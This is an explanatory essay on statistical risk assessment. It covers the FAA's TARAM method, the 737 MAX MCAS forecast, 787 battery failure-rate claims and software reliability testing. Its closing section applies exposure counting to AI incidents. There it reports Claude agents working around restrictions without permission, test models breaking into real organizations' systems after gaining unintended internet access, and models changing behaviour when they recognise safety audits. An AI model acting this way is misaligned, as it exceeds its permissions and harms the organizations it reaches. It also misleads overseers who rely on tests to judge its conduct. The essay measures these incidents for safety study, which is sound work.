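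The fleet's history cannot show which chance of fire is right either. In the draft handbook, the FAA tells engineers to check an analysis by using it to predict the past. If it predicts more than 0.5 accidents over a period that had none, the analysis is probably too pessimistic. There has been one burn-through so far. If a fire has a nine-in-ten chance of bringing the airplane down, the predicted number of crashes is 0.045 with a one-in-20 chance of fire, 0.23 with a one-in-four chance and 0.45 with an even chance, so all three assumptions pass the check.

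### The Lion Air crash and the emergency directive

In late 2018, FAA engineers had to make a similar judgment about the Boeing 737 MAX. On October 29, Lion Air Flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed in Indonesia 13 minutes after takeoff. All 189 people on board died, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

Most of what the public knows about the FAA's response comes from two sources. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the *Final Committee Report* in 2020. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General published a timeline the same year and later reviewed the FAA's risk assessments.

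A faulty sensor on the Lion Air airplane gave the flight control computer a wrong value for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Flight control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) then pushed the nose down to correct a steep angle that did not exist.

The FAA issued an emergency AD eight days after the crash, before its engineers had finished a risk analysis, as the urgent route allows. The directive reminded pilots how to handle runaway trim, in which the movable surface on the tail keeps pushing the nose up or down without a command from the crew. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA Administrator in 2019, later told the House committee in writing that the agency had already decided on a design change as the permanent fix. Until that change was made, the software stayed unchanged, and protection against another crash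 depended on the pilots' response.

### The December 2018 risk assessment

FAA engineers completed a risk analysis using the TARAM approach on December 3, 2018. They studied how MCAS responded to an angle-of-attack sensor that had "failed high", meaning it reported too large an angle. The review board considered the analysis on December 11.

The engineers assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. They expected the fleet to grow to 4,800 airplanes and last 30 years. They also assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board and five people on the ground for every 100 on board, which gives an injury ratio of 1.05.

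The FAA forecast more than 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet if the emergency AD remained in force but the software was not changed. It expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019.

The forecast depended heavily on the assumed share of crews that would fail to respond correctly. If the pilots' response was the only thing that could prevent a crash after a sensor failed, then 15 crashes with one crew in 100 failing imply about 1,500 sensor failures over the fleet's life. If the engineers had assumed that one crew in ten would fail, they would have forecast about 150 crashes.

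The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure considered the figure far too optimistic. In a simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken about ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or the airlines about the test. One failure is not enough to estimate a rate, but a test pilot's failure would be unlikely if only one crew in 100 failed.

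Airline pilots were also less prepared than the figure implies. Boeing had removed MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and from the table of differences that pilots studied when moving from the previous 737 to the MAX. The FAA had approved that transition without simulator training. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that pilots should have practiced MCAS failures and recoveries, for example in a simulator.

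Some of the relevant information reached the FAA only after the review board had met. On December 17, Boeing told the agency that its safety assessment had not analyzed wrong data from a single angle-of-attack sensor. The assessment had also treated repeated unwanted activations as no worse than one, although a crew that corrects the first must then deal with the next. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA examined MCAS itself in early 2019 and found no regulatory violation by Boeing. The engineers had therefore estimated how well pilots would handle the software before the agency completed that examination.

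### What the forecast meant

The forecast of 15 crashes assumed that nobody would ever fix the software. The House committee restated it as one fatal accident every two years, which is correct as an average over 30 years for a fleet of 4,800. But in March 2019 only 387 of the airplanes were in service.

A fleet of 4,800 airplanes flying for 30 years accumulates 144,000 airplane-years, so the forecast amounts to one crash in about 9,600 airplane-years. At that rate, 387 airplanes would average one crash about every 25 years. The second crash came 89 days after the review board met. Even if all 387 airplanes had been flying throughout those 89 days, the expected number of crashes would have been about 0.01.

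The condition was still clearly unsafe, because the forecast of 2,900 deaths was nearly 1,000 times the fleet guideline of three. The forecast would have met the guideline only if the engineers had assumed that no more than about one crew in 100,000 would fail. No plausible crew figure would have reversed the result, unlike in the capacitor example, where a modest change to one judgment does.

The crew figure mattered much more for deciding how long the fleet could keep flying. Under the 2011 handbook, the FAA's limit for a control program was also three deaths. By a rough calculation from the forecast, with Boeing still delivering about 30 airplanes a month, the fleet would have reached three expected deaths about five months after the board met and about four by July, so the planned date was close to the limit. If one crew in ten had failed, the fleet would have reached three expected deaths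 in less than three weeks.

If each airplane flew 3,000 hours a year, the forecast implies an individual risk of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, which is below both the ordinary guideline of 10⁻⁷ and the 10⁻⁶ at which the FAA considers urgent action. More than one crew in four would have had to fail for the risk to reach the urgent level.

The Lion Air crash was itself evidence against the estimate. About 240 of the airplanes had been delivered by then. Even if all of them had been flying since the FAA certified the type in March 2017, the forecast rate implied only 0.04 crashes by October 2018. One crash does not disprove the rate, because the FAA tends to study conditions that have just caused an accident, and some of those accidents will have happened by chance despite a low rate. But it was a good reason to recheck the crew figure.

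### The decision to keep flying and the second crash

The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the two crashes, which increased exposure to the risk.

Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's associate administrator for aviation safety, told the House committee's staff that pilots were part of the system and that "we rely on the pilots to do certain things". He also said he did not know the details of the risk analysis. When he briefed the committee's leaders in February 2019, the FAA described the Lion Air accident as a "one-off". The committee asked the FAA who had known about the analysis and did not get a direct answer. Nobody outside the agency can therefore tell whether the officials with the power to ground the fleet had seen the forecast.

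On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. Some FAA engineers wanted to ground the fleet soon afterward, but top officials overruled them, wanting to sort out the raw data from the two crashes first, according to AP's *Report FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023), an account of an inspector general's report.

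In that report, the inspector general found that the FAA's steps after the accidents were in line with its process for assessing risk after an event, as HSToday reported. However, according to 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded*, the inspector general also found that the FAA lacked "quantifiable human factors data, such as pilot reactions to non-normal situations". The agency had not updated its guidance in over a decade, and its engineers did not all receive the same guidance or training. The FAA agreed with all seven of the inspector general's recommendations.

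These findings support a limited defense of the decision to keep the fleet flying. The engineers found a serious danger, the agency wanted a redesign, and the calculated risk in the meantime was near the limit for a control program and below the level for urgent action. But that defense depends on the crew figure, for which the FAA had no good data, and the interim directive relied on pilots to handle a failure that few had practiced. The agency could have acted without a reliable number, since it can ground a fleet whose behavior it does not yet understand.

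The rules did not provide another safeguard on timing. Under a 2021 manual from the FAA's Seattle office, a foreseeable single failure that could cause a catastrophe was enough to make a condition unsafe, whatever the calculated risk. The sensor failure would meet this criterion. But the criterion did not affect how urgently a fix was needed, so a similar rule in 2018 would have confirmed the finding without shortening the deadline.

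### The National Academies evaluation

After the crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which called for an outside study of TARAM. A National Academies committee assessed the method and made 13 recommendations in 2022, most with deadlines of six to 18 months.

The committee's first concern was data. The FAA did not always specify which sources engineers should use, so two engineers could analyze the same problem and get different results. No agreement required manufacturers or airlines to supply data on time. Engineers also had no measure of uncertainty for most inputs.

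The committee's second concern was that the method left out important causes of accidents. Certification analysts draw fault trees, diagrams that trace a system failure back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. TARAM had no systematic link to these trees, even though they can reveal causes that an engineer working from a few service reports would miss. It also had no way to assess how reliably flight, cabin and maintenance crews would act. Both this gap and the lack of a method for software errors mattered for MCAS, because the software's response to a bad sensor led to an accident only if the crew failed to stop it.

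Other industries have methods for estimating human error. In nuclear power, according to the National Academies, analysts usually break the required response into small tasks, work out how each could go wrong, and assign each a basic error rate, often from simulator records. They adjust the rates for conditions such as stress, fatigue and training, then combine them into a probability that the whole response fails. For the 737 MAX, an analyst could have started from records of crews handling runaway trim and raised the error rate to account for a fault that kept coming back and pilots who had not trained on the system.

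The committee wanted the FAA to find out whether an existing method would work and, if none did, to develop one for aviation. It did not recommend copying a nuclear method unchanged. Many older nuclear methods treat a task as a fixed list of steps, which suits a slow procedure better than a fast-changing cockpit emergency. Software methods also had problems, including the many tests they need and the risk that test conditions do not match real use.

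The third concern was that TARAM did not account for engineers' uncertainty about the true failure rate, although it treats some events as random, such as when a part fails. Some engineers chose to run sensitivity studies, in which they changed one input at a time and recalculated the risk, but they had no guidance on how wide a range to try.

The committee objected that changing one input at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Suppose a condition has an estimated fleet risk of 0.006 weighted events, and the true value of each of three inputs might be twice its estimate. Doubling any one input gives 0.012, which is still below two-thirds of the guideline, so the engineer could close the case. If all three are too low, the risk is 0.048, more than twice the guideline. If each input independently has an even chance of being too low, there is a one in eight chance that all three are.

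The committee therefore recommended quantitative uncertainty analysis, to the extent practical. In this analysis, the engineer gives each input a range of possible values, with a probability for each, instead of a single number. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for every input, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times. The result is a range of possible risks that reflects how likely each combination of input values is.

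The review board would then compare the whole spread with the guideline. The National Academies considered the decision clear if the spread lies entirely on one side. If the spread overlaps the guideline, the board should take special care, even when the central estimate is well within the guideline. It could ask for more data or give more weight to other protections, such as safety margins and backup systems. The capacitor example would overlap, because the uncertainty in the burn-through rate alone could put the risk anywhere from far below the guideline to far above it.

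The committee also found no documented independent review of TARAM results or of the decisions that relied on them, and no formal training program. It recommended that the FAA address both gaps and ensure that the Administrator and senior staff understood the results for serious cases. The head of aviation safety, for example, did not know the details of the MAX analysis.

### Sensitivity studies and statements of confidence

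The FAA lists the committee's recommendations among its reasons for revising its order on in-service safety. The draft handbook contains more detailed instructions for dealing with uncertainty. If data are lacking, the engineer makes a best estimate and writes down the reasons. The FAA recommends a sensitivity study whenever the engineer has relied on judgment, particularly if the risk is above two-thirds of a guideline.

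For the study, the engineer chooses a high and a low value for an input, records the reasons for both, and recalculates the risk with each. The FAA advises changing only one or two inputs, because setting every input to its worst value at once would direct the board's attention to unrealistic outcomes. It lists conditional probabilities that depend on human reliability as typical inputs to test.

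A study of this kind would have shown the board that its schedule for the 737 MAX depended on a number for which nobody had good data. With values from one crew in 100 to one in four, the forecast would have ranged from 15 to 375 crashes, and the time to reach three expected deaths from about five months to about a week.

The FAA also wants the engineer to state in writing how confident they are in each variable and in the final risk values, and to include the manufacturer's confidence if they know it. These statements are qualitative, so an engineer might write "low confidence" beside the crew figure. The review board considers confidence, but the FAA does not specify how much a low rating should change the board's decision.

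The sensitivity study is only recommended, so a board could legally receive an analysis with a highly uncertain input and no test of how much that input affected the result.

### Best estimates and cautious estimates

The FAA forbids engineers to inflate a risk estimate to allow for uncertainty, and it also warns them against unrealistic optimism. The ban on inflated estimates is sensible because cautious values multiply. If one engineer doubles five inputs to be safe and another doubles only two, their estimates rise 32-fold and fourfold, and the FAA can no longer tell which problem should come first when staff are short.

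Best estimates also suit the guidelines, which the FAA had checked against its past decisions. If engineers started adding margins to their estimates, the guidelines would become stricter without anyone deciding to change them. The review board would also struggle to tell how much margin the result already included, and might add more.

The main argument for caution is that a missed danger can kill everyone on an airplane, while an unnecessary directive costs airlines money and takes staff away from other problems. Best estimates can also be unintentionally optimistic, especially when the manufacturer supplies the judgment. Boeing was presumably giving its best estimate when it predicted that a broken MD-11 bearing race would not make the lugs fail.

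The term "best estimate" also poses a mathematical problem. Suppose the engineers thought that the crew failure rate was equally likely to be one in ten or one in 1,000. The expected number of crashes depends on the average of the two rates, which is about one in 20. An engineer who was neither careless nor biased might still choose one in 100 as the middle value, since it is ten times the lower rate and a tenth of the higher one. That choice would give only a fifth of the expected deaths.

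Fleet risk is an expected value, but the FAA's rule for rare events uses a median. If a condition has never occurred, the draft handbook lets engineers estimate its frequency as 0.693 divided by the hours flown. At that rate, the fleet would have had a 50% chance of no occurrences so far. A cautious engineer might instead use the rate that gives only a 5% chance of no occurrences. That rate is about 3.0 divided by the hours flown, more than four times as high. The expected rate usually lies between these two figures, at a point that depends on what the engineer believed before seeing the record.

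The stronger position is probably to keep deliberate margins out of the inputs, use averages that reflect the full range of uncertainty, and apply caution when making the decision. The board could then see how likely the risk was to exceed the guideline and choose how much of that chance to accept. The committee's recommendations would allow this, but the FAA has adopted only part of them:

| The committee's recommendation | The revised order and draft handbook |
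|---|---|
| Agreements on the data that manufacturers, suppliers and airlines provide | Encouragement of voluntary agreements with manufacturers |
| An evaluation of quantitative methods for shared causes of failure | Advice to consider consulting specialists when probabilities are not independent |
| A data set on the performance of flight, cabin and maintenance crews | No data set; human reliability is a suggested subject for sensitivity studies |
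| Methods for software reliability | No method |
| Quantitative uncertainty analysis where practical | Sensitivity studies, usually of one or two inputs |
| A protocol for using uncertainty in decisions | Qualitative statements of confidence, with no rule for a range that overlaps a guideline |
| A study of independent peer review | A required check by someone who did not do the analysis, who may be a colleague |

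In 2021 the FAA told the NTSB that it was forming a group to coordinate its work on human factors after the 737 MAX accidents. The FAA is also building a searchable database of earlier risk analyses, including those that involved a crew's response. An engineer estimating how many crews will fail could then start from earlier figures, although some of those may also be guesses.

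## Testing a claimed failure rate against fleet events

The calculations so far help the FAA decide whether a fleet is dangerous now. Events in service can also help show whether a claim the manufacturer made about the design before the airplane entered service was true. The two answers can differ, because a part may fail a hundred times as often as its maker predicted and still harm nobody if something else on the airplane contains the failure.

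The FAA's draft handbook forbids engineers to use TARAM to judge past certification. Anyone else who knows the number of failures and flight hours can still test a claimed failure rate, as accident investigators did after two battery failures on the Boeing 787.

### The 787 batteries

The 787 carries two lithium-ion batteries of the same eight-cell model. One is the main battery, and the other is for the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies power on the ground. On January 7, 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at a gate in Boston, and a mechanic found the auxiliary battery on fire. Nine days later, the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight from Yamaguchi to Tokyo, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu. In the Boston battery, a short circuit inside one cell caused thermal runaway, an uncontrollable rise in temperature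 and pressure, that spread to the other seven cells.

The FAA issued an emergency AD on the day of the second failure and grounded the US fleet. It cited leaking flammable electrolyte, heat damage and smoke on two airplanes, and did not need a failure rate to determine that the condition was unsafe.

During certification, Boeing estimated that a battery cell would vent, or release gas under pressure, about once in 10 million flight hours. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours when the second battery vented.

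The estimate came from GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the batteries. It had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, none of which had failed. GS Yuasa calculated a failure rate from that record, adjusted it for the difference in capacity, and assumed that the 787 cells would fail at a similar rate. The NTSB found no documented analysis comparing the demands on the two kinds of cell or their operating environments. Changes of altitude, for example, stress only the airplane's cells.

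### How many events the claim predicts

The expected number of events under a claim is the claimed rate multiplied by the exposure:

m = 10⁻⁷ per hour × 52,000 hours = 0.0052

If events happen independently and at a constant rate, the number that actually occur follows the Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly k events is

P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ ÷ k!

and the chance of two or more is 1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + m). With m at 0.0052, that is 1.35 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 74,000. Either something extremely unlikely happened to the 787 in January 2013 or the true rate was well above the claimed one.

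The result holds up against two obvious objections. First, Boeing may have meant the rate to apply to each battery, which would double the fleet's exposure. The expected number of events is then 0.0104, and the chance of two or more is still only one in 19,000. Second, people tend to check a claim after something has gone wrong, and many claims are made about an airliner. But if 1,000 such claims were all true and each had the original expected number of events, 0.0052, the chance that at least one would show two or more events is a little over 1%.

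Dependence between the events would matter more. If both batteries had come from one bad production batch, the two failures would be closer to a single piece of evidence. The chance of at least one event if the claimed rate were correct is about one in 190, which is still strong evidence against the claim, but not overwhelming.

The Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB, 2014) later counted three cases of overheating cells in less than 250,000 hours. The third should be counted separately because the fleet had by then returned to service with a redesigned battery. It is one event in under 200,000 hours, when 0.02 events would be expected at the old claimed rate. The redesigned cells may therefore also vent more often than Boeing first predicted.

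By then, however, venting was much less dangerous. The FAA's second directive, in April 2013, required a sealed steel enclosure around each battery and a titanium duct to carry heat and gas out of the airplane. A cell that vented inside the new enclosure could be evidence against Boeing's old estimate without making the airplane unsafe. In March 2014 a joint FAA and Boeing team that reviewed the whole airplane found that the 787 "met its intended safety level". In November the NTSB, which was reviewing the safety analysis for the battery, concluded that Boeing and its suppliers had underestimated both how often a cell would fail and how bad the result could be.

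### When a confident prior hides the evidence

One in 74,000 is the probability of the events if the claim is true, which is different from the probability that the claim is true given the events. To calculate the second, an analyst has to estimate how probable the claim was before the events and then update that estimate with the data using Bayes' theorem.

For a failure rate λ, the convenient way to write down a prior is the gamma distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. In effect, the analyst behaves as if they had already seen α events in β hours, so the prior average rate is α ÷ β. After x real events in t real hours, the updated belief is another gamma distribution with parameters α + x and β + t, and the new average is

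(α + x) ÷ (β + t)

All the priors in this table have an average of 10⁻⁷, Boeing's figure, but they differ in how much imaginary experience stands behind it:

| Prior | Average rate after two events in 52,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 10 events in 100 million hours | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 event in 10 million hours | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1 events in 1 million hours | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 events in 100,000 hours | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

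The rate in service was 2 ÷ 52,000, or 3.8 × 10⁻⁵. An analyst who started with the first prior would raise the estimate by only a fifth and still roughly believe the original claim. The arithmetic is correct, but this prior allows only for random variation in the rate of a well-understood failure. It does not allow for the possibility that the failure was misunderstood, which is what had happened.

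A better prior has two parts. Suppose the analyst gives a 99% chance that the safety analysis was sound, and uses the first prior in the table for that case. The other 1% is the chance that the analysis missed something. If it did, the analyst assumes a rate of around one in 100,000 hours, with a wide spread (α = 1, β = 100,000). The chance of two events in 52,000 hours is about 0.000015 if the analysis was sound and about 0.077 if it was not, some 5,200 times as high. The two events therefore raise the probability that the analysis was wrong from 1% to 98%, and the average rate to about one in 50,000 hours. The Boston fire alone would have raised that probability to about 31%.

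The starting figure of 1% is a guess, but the conclusion holds even if the guess is considerably off. An analyst who started with a probability of one in 1,000 that the rate is really 10⁻⁵ would end at 84% after the two events, and one who started at about one in 5,000 would end at about 50%. The starting probability also matters before anything fails. A 1% chance that the rate is really 10⁻⁵ raises the average rate to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, twice the claimed rate.

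The record suggests that the doubt should have been much larger than 1% in 2011, when the 787 was certified. Boeing's belief that a runaway cell would not set off its neighbors relied mainly on one test in 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into a cell of a preproduction battery. The JTSB criticized the test because the battery case was not grounded, although it is on the airplane. In the JTSB's own tests, thermal runaway spread in both grounded batteries but not in the ungrounded one, though temperature may also have contributed. The NTSB also reports that a 787 battery caught fire while charging in November 2006, during development, and that another vented during a system test in July 2009. Engineers' explanations pointed to the test conditions, but the suspected cause in both cases included an internal short circuit.

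Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had described the general problem two decades earlier, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They wrote that there is always a chance that reality will violate some of an analysis's assumptions, and that the analyst needs some idea of how large that chance is. Two of their examples fit the battery closely: whether a new product is representative of the population from which its failure rate comes, and whether a fault tree has all its branches. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that analysts should treat doubt about a safety claim formally, because they can rarely assert one with certainty. Much of that doubt comes from lack of knowledge, so they expect expert judgment to remain important.

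### What a record without failures shows

GS Yuasa had no failures to count, as is common when estimating the rate of a rare event. The FAA's estimate for such cases is 0.693 divided by the exposure, and a more cautious one is 3 divided by the exposure. Both come from the Poisson formula, which gives the chance of no events in T hours as e^(−λT), where λ is the hourly failure rate. Setting that chance to one half gives λ = ln 2 ÷ T, and setting it to 5% gives λ = 2.996 ÷ T, the usual 95% upper bound on the rate.

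The two figures also have a Bayesian interpretation. If the analyst initially treats all rates as equally likely, then after T hours without an event the rate has a median of 0.693 ÷ T, a mean of 1 ÷ T, and a 95% chance of being below 3 ÷ T. The FAA's figure is the median, which is about 30% below the mean used to calculate expected deaths. Under the same initial assumption, a fleet with 10 million hours and no failures has only a 50% chance of flying the next 10 million hours without one.

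If the 787 had reached 52,000 hours without a cell venting, the upper bound on the venting rate would have been 3 ÷ 52,000, or 5.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is nearly 600 times the claimed rate. A clean record would have given the claim almost no support, although two events were enough to discredit it. To support the claim at the 95% level, the fleet would have needed 30 million hours without a venting event. A new airliner type takes many years to reach that total, if it ever does.

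GS Yuasa's industrial cells could easily have accumulated enough hours to support the claimed rate. A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for an eight-cell battery means 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for each cell, and showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher takes 240 million cell-hours without a failure. If 14,000 cells run continuously, they accumulate that in about two years. The rate may therefore have been a fair estimate for industrial cells, but it did not hold in the airplane, and more hours on industrial cells would not have helped.

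The nail test also recorded zero events, but it was a single trial. At the same 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a chance as high as 95% that runaway spreads.

### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

A manufacturer would need three billion hours without a catastrophic failure to demonstrate the certification target of one in a billion hours. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) worked out what that means for software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are there from the first day, but it still fails randomly because the inputs that expose those faults arrive at random. A tester can therefore treat a program as a black box with a failure rate.

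One example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. With one copy on test, the expected time to the first failure is 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing ten copies at once reduces this to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 reduces it to 114 years. Fault-tolerant flight computers are expensive, so testers rarely have more than ten.

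Developers usually find a bug, fix it and test again, which lowers the failure rate. They can use statistical reliability growth models to extrapolate the fall, hoping to reach the target with less testing. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input had dropped from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the last, and at ten inputs a second the wait for the 23rd alone would be 340,000 years. For the six programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

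Running the tests faster than real time helps only some systems. If a program receives one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the black-box test shortens to 1.3 years. A flight control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so tests at that speed save no time, and checking whether each answer was right often takes longer than producing it.

Butler and Finelli reject redundancy as another way to avoid long tests, because nobody can show that separately written programs fail independently. If two programs did, and each failed in one hour in 100,000, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers may make the same mistakes, and an experiment that could rule out rare joint failures would take as long as testing the whole system.

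Littlewood and Strigini approached the same problem by considering what the available evidence can support. They found that combining test results, the record of earlier products, the structure of the system and the quality of the engineering supports a stronger claim than any one of them alone, but one still far too weak to show that a system meets the target. A team might build a system that met the target, but would not know it until the product had seen very extensive use. They thought better mathematics would not help, because the evidence itself is missing.

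Practitioners have drawn opposite lessons from this. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reports that some respected engineers want to stop using probabilities for design faults, which they consider a waste of effort and a temptation to self-delusion. Others cite the 1993 argument to defend the existing rules for airliner software, under which developers follow prescribed practices without calculating a failure rate for the code. Littlewood and Strigini accept neither position. They argue that without probabilities nobody can compare one set of practices with another, and that a calculation that leaves little confidence in a system before it enters service is "a benefit, not a defect".

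They also write that the lowest failure probability anyone can credibly claim depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it. Other writers misread their paper as setting a fixed limit, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per use. Faster computers have since made far longer simulated tests possible, so the doubt is now about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software but also states that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

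Engineers can design the system so that its safety does not depend on a failure rate they cannot prove. In the early 1990s, British nuclear regulators' guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protection. Boeing eventually did something similar with the battery. If the steel enclosure and duct contain the effects of a venting cell, they protect the aircraft whether a cell vents once in 10 million hours or once in 26,000, and a test can demonstrate that containment in a reasonable time.

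### The FAA's check against the past

TARAM includes a back-check of the claimed rate, in which an engineer uses the analysis to predict how many accidents the fleet should already have had. If there have been none, the FAA treats a prediction above 0.5 as a sign that the analysis overstates the risk. If the analysis predicts several, the draft says it is "certainly" conservative.

The Poisson formula gives the chance that a fleet would have no accidents even though the analysis was exactly right:

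| Predicted past accidents | Chance of none |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 5% |

At the FAA's threshold, a clean record is the most likely result even when the analysis is accurate, so it is weak evidence about the estimate's accuracy. Suppose the engineer already thinks there is a 70% chance that the estimate is ten times too high. Seeing no accidents when 0.5 were predicted raises that only to 79%. By the usual 5% standard, a clean record would contradict only a prediction of about three or more accidents, and even then "certainly" would be too strong.

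The rule is easier to defend in context, because the draft offers it for cases where the engineer already suspects that an estimate is too high, typically the estimated chance that mechanics will miss a crack. The draft says to review the inputs and remove any mistakes. It does not say to scale the result down until it fits, and elsewhere it warns against adjusting values only to match expectations.

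Routine use of the check, though, would bias estimates downward. Suppose 100 accurate analyses each predict one past accident. By chance, about 37 of those fleets will have had none. If engineers halve the estimates for those 37 and leave the others alone, the total forecast for the same amount of future flying will be about 18% too low.

The back-check can catch few errors in the analysis of the cracked wing spars. The engineer fitted the crack curve to three cracks, and this kind of fit always predicts about as many past failures as it was fitted to. With a one-in-20 chance that a crack goes undetected, the analysis therefore predicts about 0.15 past breakups, and it passes. It would also pass with a chance of one in six, which would raise the fleet risk from 0.16 weighted events to about 0.53, or with a chance of one in 200, which would lower the risk to 0.016, below the guideline of 0.02.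 The back-check can never flag an estimate as too low for a fleet that has had no accidents.

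## Counting events and exposure for AI systems

Testing the claim about the 787 battery required the number of failures and the number of flight hours. Testing a safety claim about an AI model similarly requires a count of events and a measure of use. Airlines log every airplane's flight hours, and battery fires are easy to detect. AI developers have no standard unit of use, they change their products every few weeks, and they find some events only when they search old records.

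### Choosing a unit of exposure

People use an AI model in conversations or as an agent that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. A developer could measure use in responses, conversations, agent runs or hours of autonomous work.

Suppose a model handles a million conversations in one month, each with five responses. It also does 50,000 agent runs, each with 200 responses and two hours of work. One in 100 agent runs meets a restriction, such as a blocked website. In ten of those runs, the agent gets around the restriction without permission.

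| Unit | Exposure in the month | Rate of events |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 15 million | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Conversation or agent run | 1.05 million | 1 in 105,000 |
| Hour of autonomous work | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Agent run | 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Encounter with a restriction | 500 | 1 in 50 |

All five rates are correct, but the highest is 30,000 times the lowest. A developer could quote the first row to reassure the public, while a critic could quote the last.

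The most useful unit of exposure is the one whose count rises and falls with the number of events. For wing fatigue, that unit is the flight. In the invented month, it is probably the encounter with a restriction. If users set harder tasks the next month and twice as many runs encounter a restriction, the rate per run will double even though the model is the same, while the rate per encounter will stay at one in 50.

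Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described real behavior of this kind. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company attributes most of the unintended actions it disclosed in October 2026 to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. The drawback of counting encounters is that someone has to find them in the records, whereas a server automatically counts responses and runs.

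Hours of autonomous work most resemble flight hours, and they account for differences in run length, from minutes to more than a day. But a model does more work per hour on faster computers, so its rate of events per hour would rise even if its behavior stayed the same.

### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were instructed to attack a fictional target and were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, according to its statement as quoted by Willison (2026).

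The three incidents involved six runs, which gives a rate of one incident per 47,000 runs, or one affected run per 23,500. Four of the six runs were repeats of one test and attacked the same organization, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. With only three incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the incident rate extends from about one in 230,000 runs to one in 16,000, a 14-fold range.

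The choice of records made a much larger difference. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that the July search had missed a set of transcripts, the written records of runs, that contained a fourth incident. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other incidents as severe. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. That is about 2,600 times lower than the July rate, although the number of known incidents had gone up.

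Most of the added transcripts probably came from situations in which a break-in was very unlikely, so the lower figure does not mean that the models were safer than Anthropic had thought. The most informative denominator would be the runs in which a model had orders to attack something and could reach the internet, and the rate in those runs could be far above one in 47,000. Calculating an hourly rate would also require the length of every such run. The seven affected runs lasted 10 to 34 hours each.

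### Which versions belong to one fleet

The FAA treats airplanes that share a design as one fleet, and a type design changes slowly. An AI product consists of its weights (the numbers the developer sets by training), standing instructions, tools, and safeguards such as filters that block some requests. The developer can change any of these within weeks, sometimes without changing the product's name.

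Successive versions of an AI model can differ considerably. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures on how often a model internally treated a safety audit as a test and let this affect a choice. This happened in 32% of audit transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. If one trait can change that much across a few releases, a rate of misbehavior measured on the first model may not hold for the last.

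Developers nevertheless use evidence from earlier models to assess new ones. Anthropic's risk report covering Claude Opus 4.6 has an appendix on the model's continuity with past models, included partly as evidence against deception that would undermine its tests. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August 2026 report called one internal model broadly similar to two earlier ones and another "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". But similar capability is weak evidence of a similar rate of misbehavior, because a change in training can affect one without the other.

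The causal chain is a better guide to which exposure to pool. The four break-ins involved four different models, but one outside partner had built all the tests. An analyst estimating how often a misconfigured test exposes the internet should pool that partner's tests across models, but should separate the models when estimating how readily a model attacks a real company. Neither estimate applies directly to the public products, because the tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic ships with its released models.

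After an update, the analyst can count old exposure at a reduced weight:

Effective exposure = w × old exposure + new exposure

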